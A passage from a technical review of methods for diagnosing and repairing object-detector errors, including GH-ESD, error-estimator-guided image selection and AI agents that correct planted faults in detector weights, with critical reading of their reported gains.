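A diagnosis is more useful if it leads to a better repair than the developer could have made without it. Petsiuk and colleagues left such repairs to future work. Andres and colleagues, who studied detectors for robot workplaces, evaluated the quality of the explanations, but that doesn't show whether the explanations would help anyone improve the detector.

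Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attempted a repair in *GH-ESD*, which explains errors in words instead of heat maps. A language model generates descriptions of likely failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits the description. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

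Fine-tuning Faster R-CNN on 3,252 COCO images that contain bicycles, guided by the description of hidden bicycles, raised the AP for bicycles from 27.20 to 33.59, averaged over three runs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 28.58. Average recall was 47.09 with guided fine-tuning and 41.14 with ordinary fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the description, because the guided version used a learning rate five times as high. It also grouped objects by class and by whether the image showed a partly hidden bicycle, then averaged the loss within each group. This gives rare classes more weight even if the description is useless.

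The method is supposed to shift weight towards difficult groups during training, but with the published settings it hardly does so. After every step, it multiplies a group's weight $q$ by a factor that depends on the group's loss $L$:

$$q\leftarrow q\,e^{\eta L},\qquad \eta=10^{-5}$$

Ten passes through the images take about 2,000 steps. With a loss of 1 at every step, the weight rises by only 2%. A fairer control would use the same learning rate and grouping but assign the "partly hidden" label at random.

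Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, used a detector's internal features to choose new training images. They trained an estimator to predict whether each of YOLOv8n's boxes was wrong and in what way, then selected images whose predicted errors would matter most for AP. The internal features helped the estimator identify errors in 15 of 16 conditions. They helped it identify false alarms, duplicates and badly placed boxes in all 16 conditions, but wrong classes in only two.

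The benefit after retraining was small. Compared with choosing images at random, the average mAP over the labelling rounds changed by +0.62 and +0.07 points in two runs on driving photographs, and by −0.12 and +0.19 on COCO. The comparison also leaves out the 1,500 labelled images needed for the estimator itself, nearly half as many as each round added for the driving data.

Finding more errors didn't guarantee a better detector either. In a separate comparison of one labelling round, choosing images with unusual features found more errors than Nakaya and colleagues' method, but mAP after retraining was 0.31 points lower on the driving data and 0.63 lower on COCO. On the driving data, shuffling the internal features between images gave a result 0.095 points higher than using the real ones, so the gain on that data is poor evidence that the features helped.

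The clearest examples of repair involve faults that researchers planted. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), AI agents had to find and correct faults in a detector without being told what the faults were. Two of the faults affected how the detector's head encodes boxes, and the agents identified and reversed both exactly in all six runs.

Another fault affected the class scores. The final layer adds a constant, or bias, to each class score, including the one for background. These biases start at zero. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class, the gradients of the training loss with respect to the biases add up to zero:

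$$\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)=1-1=0$$

The biases should therefore add up to about zero after training. Two of the three agents found a sum of 6.03, all of it in the background bias, and subtracted it without using labelled images. An extra 6.03 multiplies the odds of "background" against any object class by about 400, so the detector would miss many objects. Adding a constant to the background score doesn't change the gradient of an object's score before it is converted to a probability, so a map of that gradient would look the same with and without this fault.

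No edit lowered AP, whereas retraining the whole detector lowered it for three of the five types of fault. The study reports that 7 of the 15 faulty detectors were repaired, but it also describes success in all nine runs with the three faults above, so the count may be based on a stricter criterion. The agents also had an advantage developers rarely have, because some of the planted faults had an exact correction. Subtracting a single number probably wouldn't fix a detector that misses partly hidden bicycles, for example.
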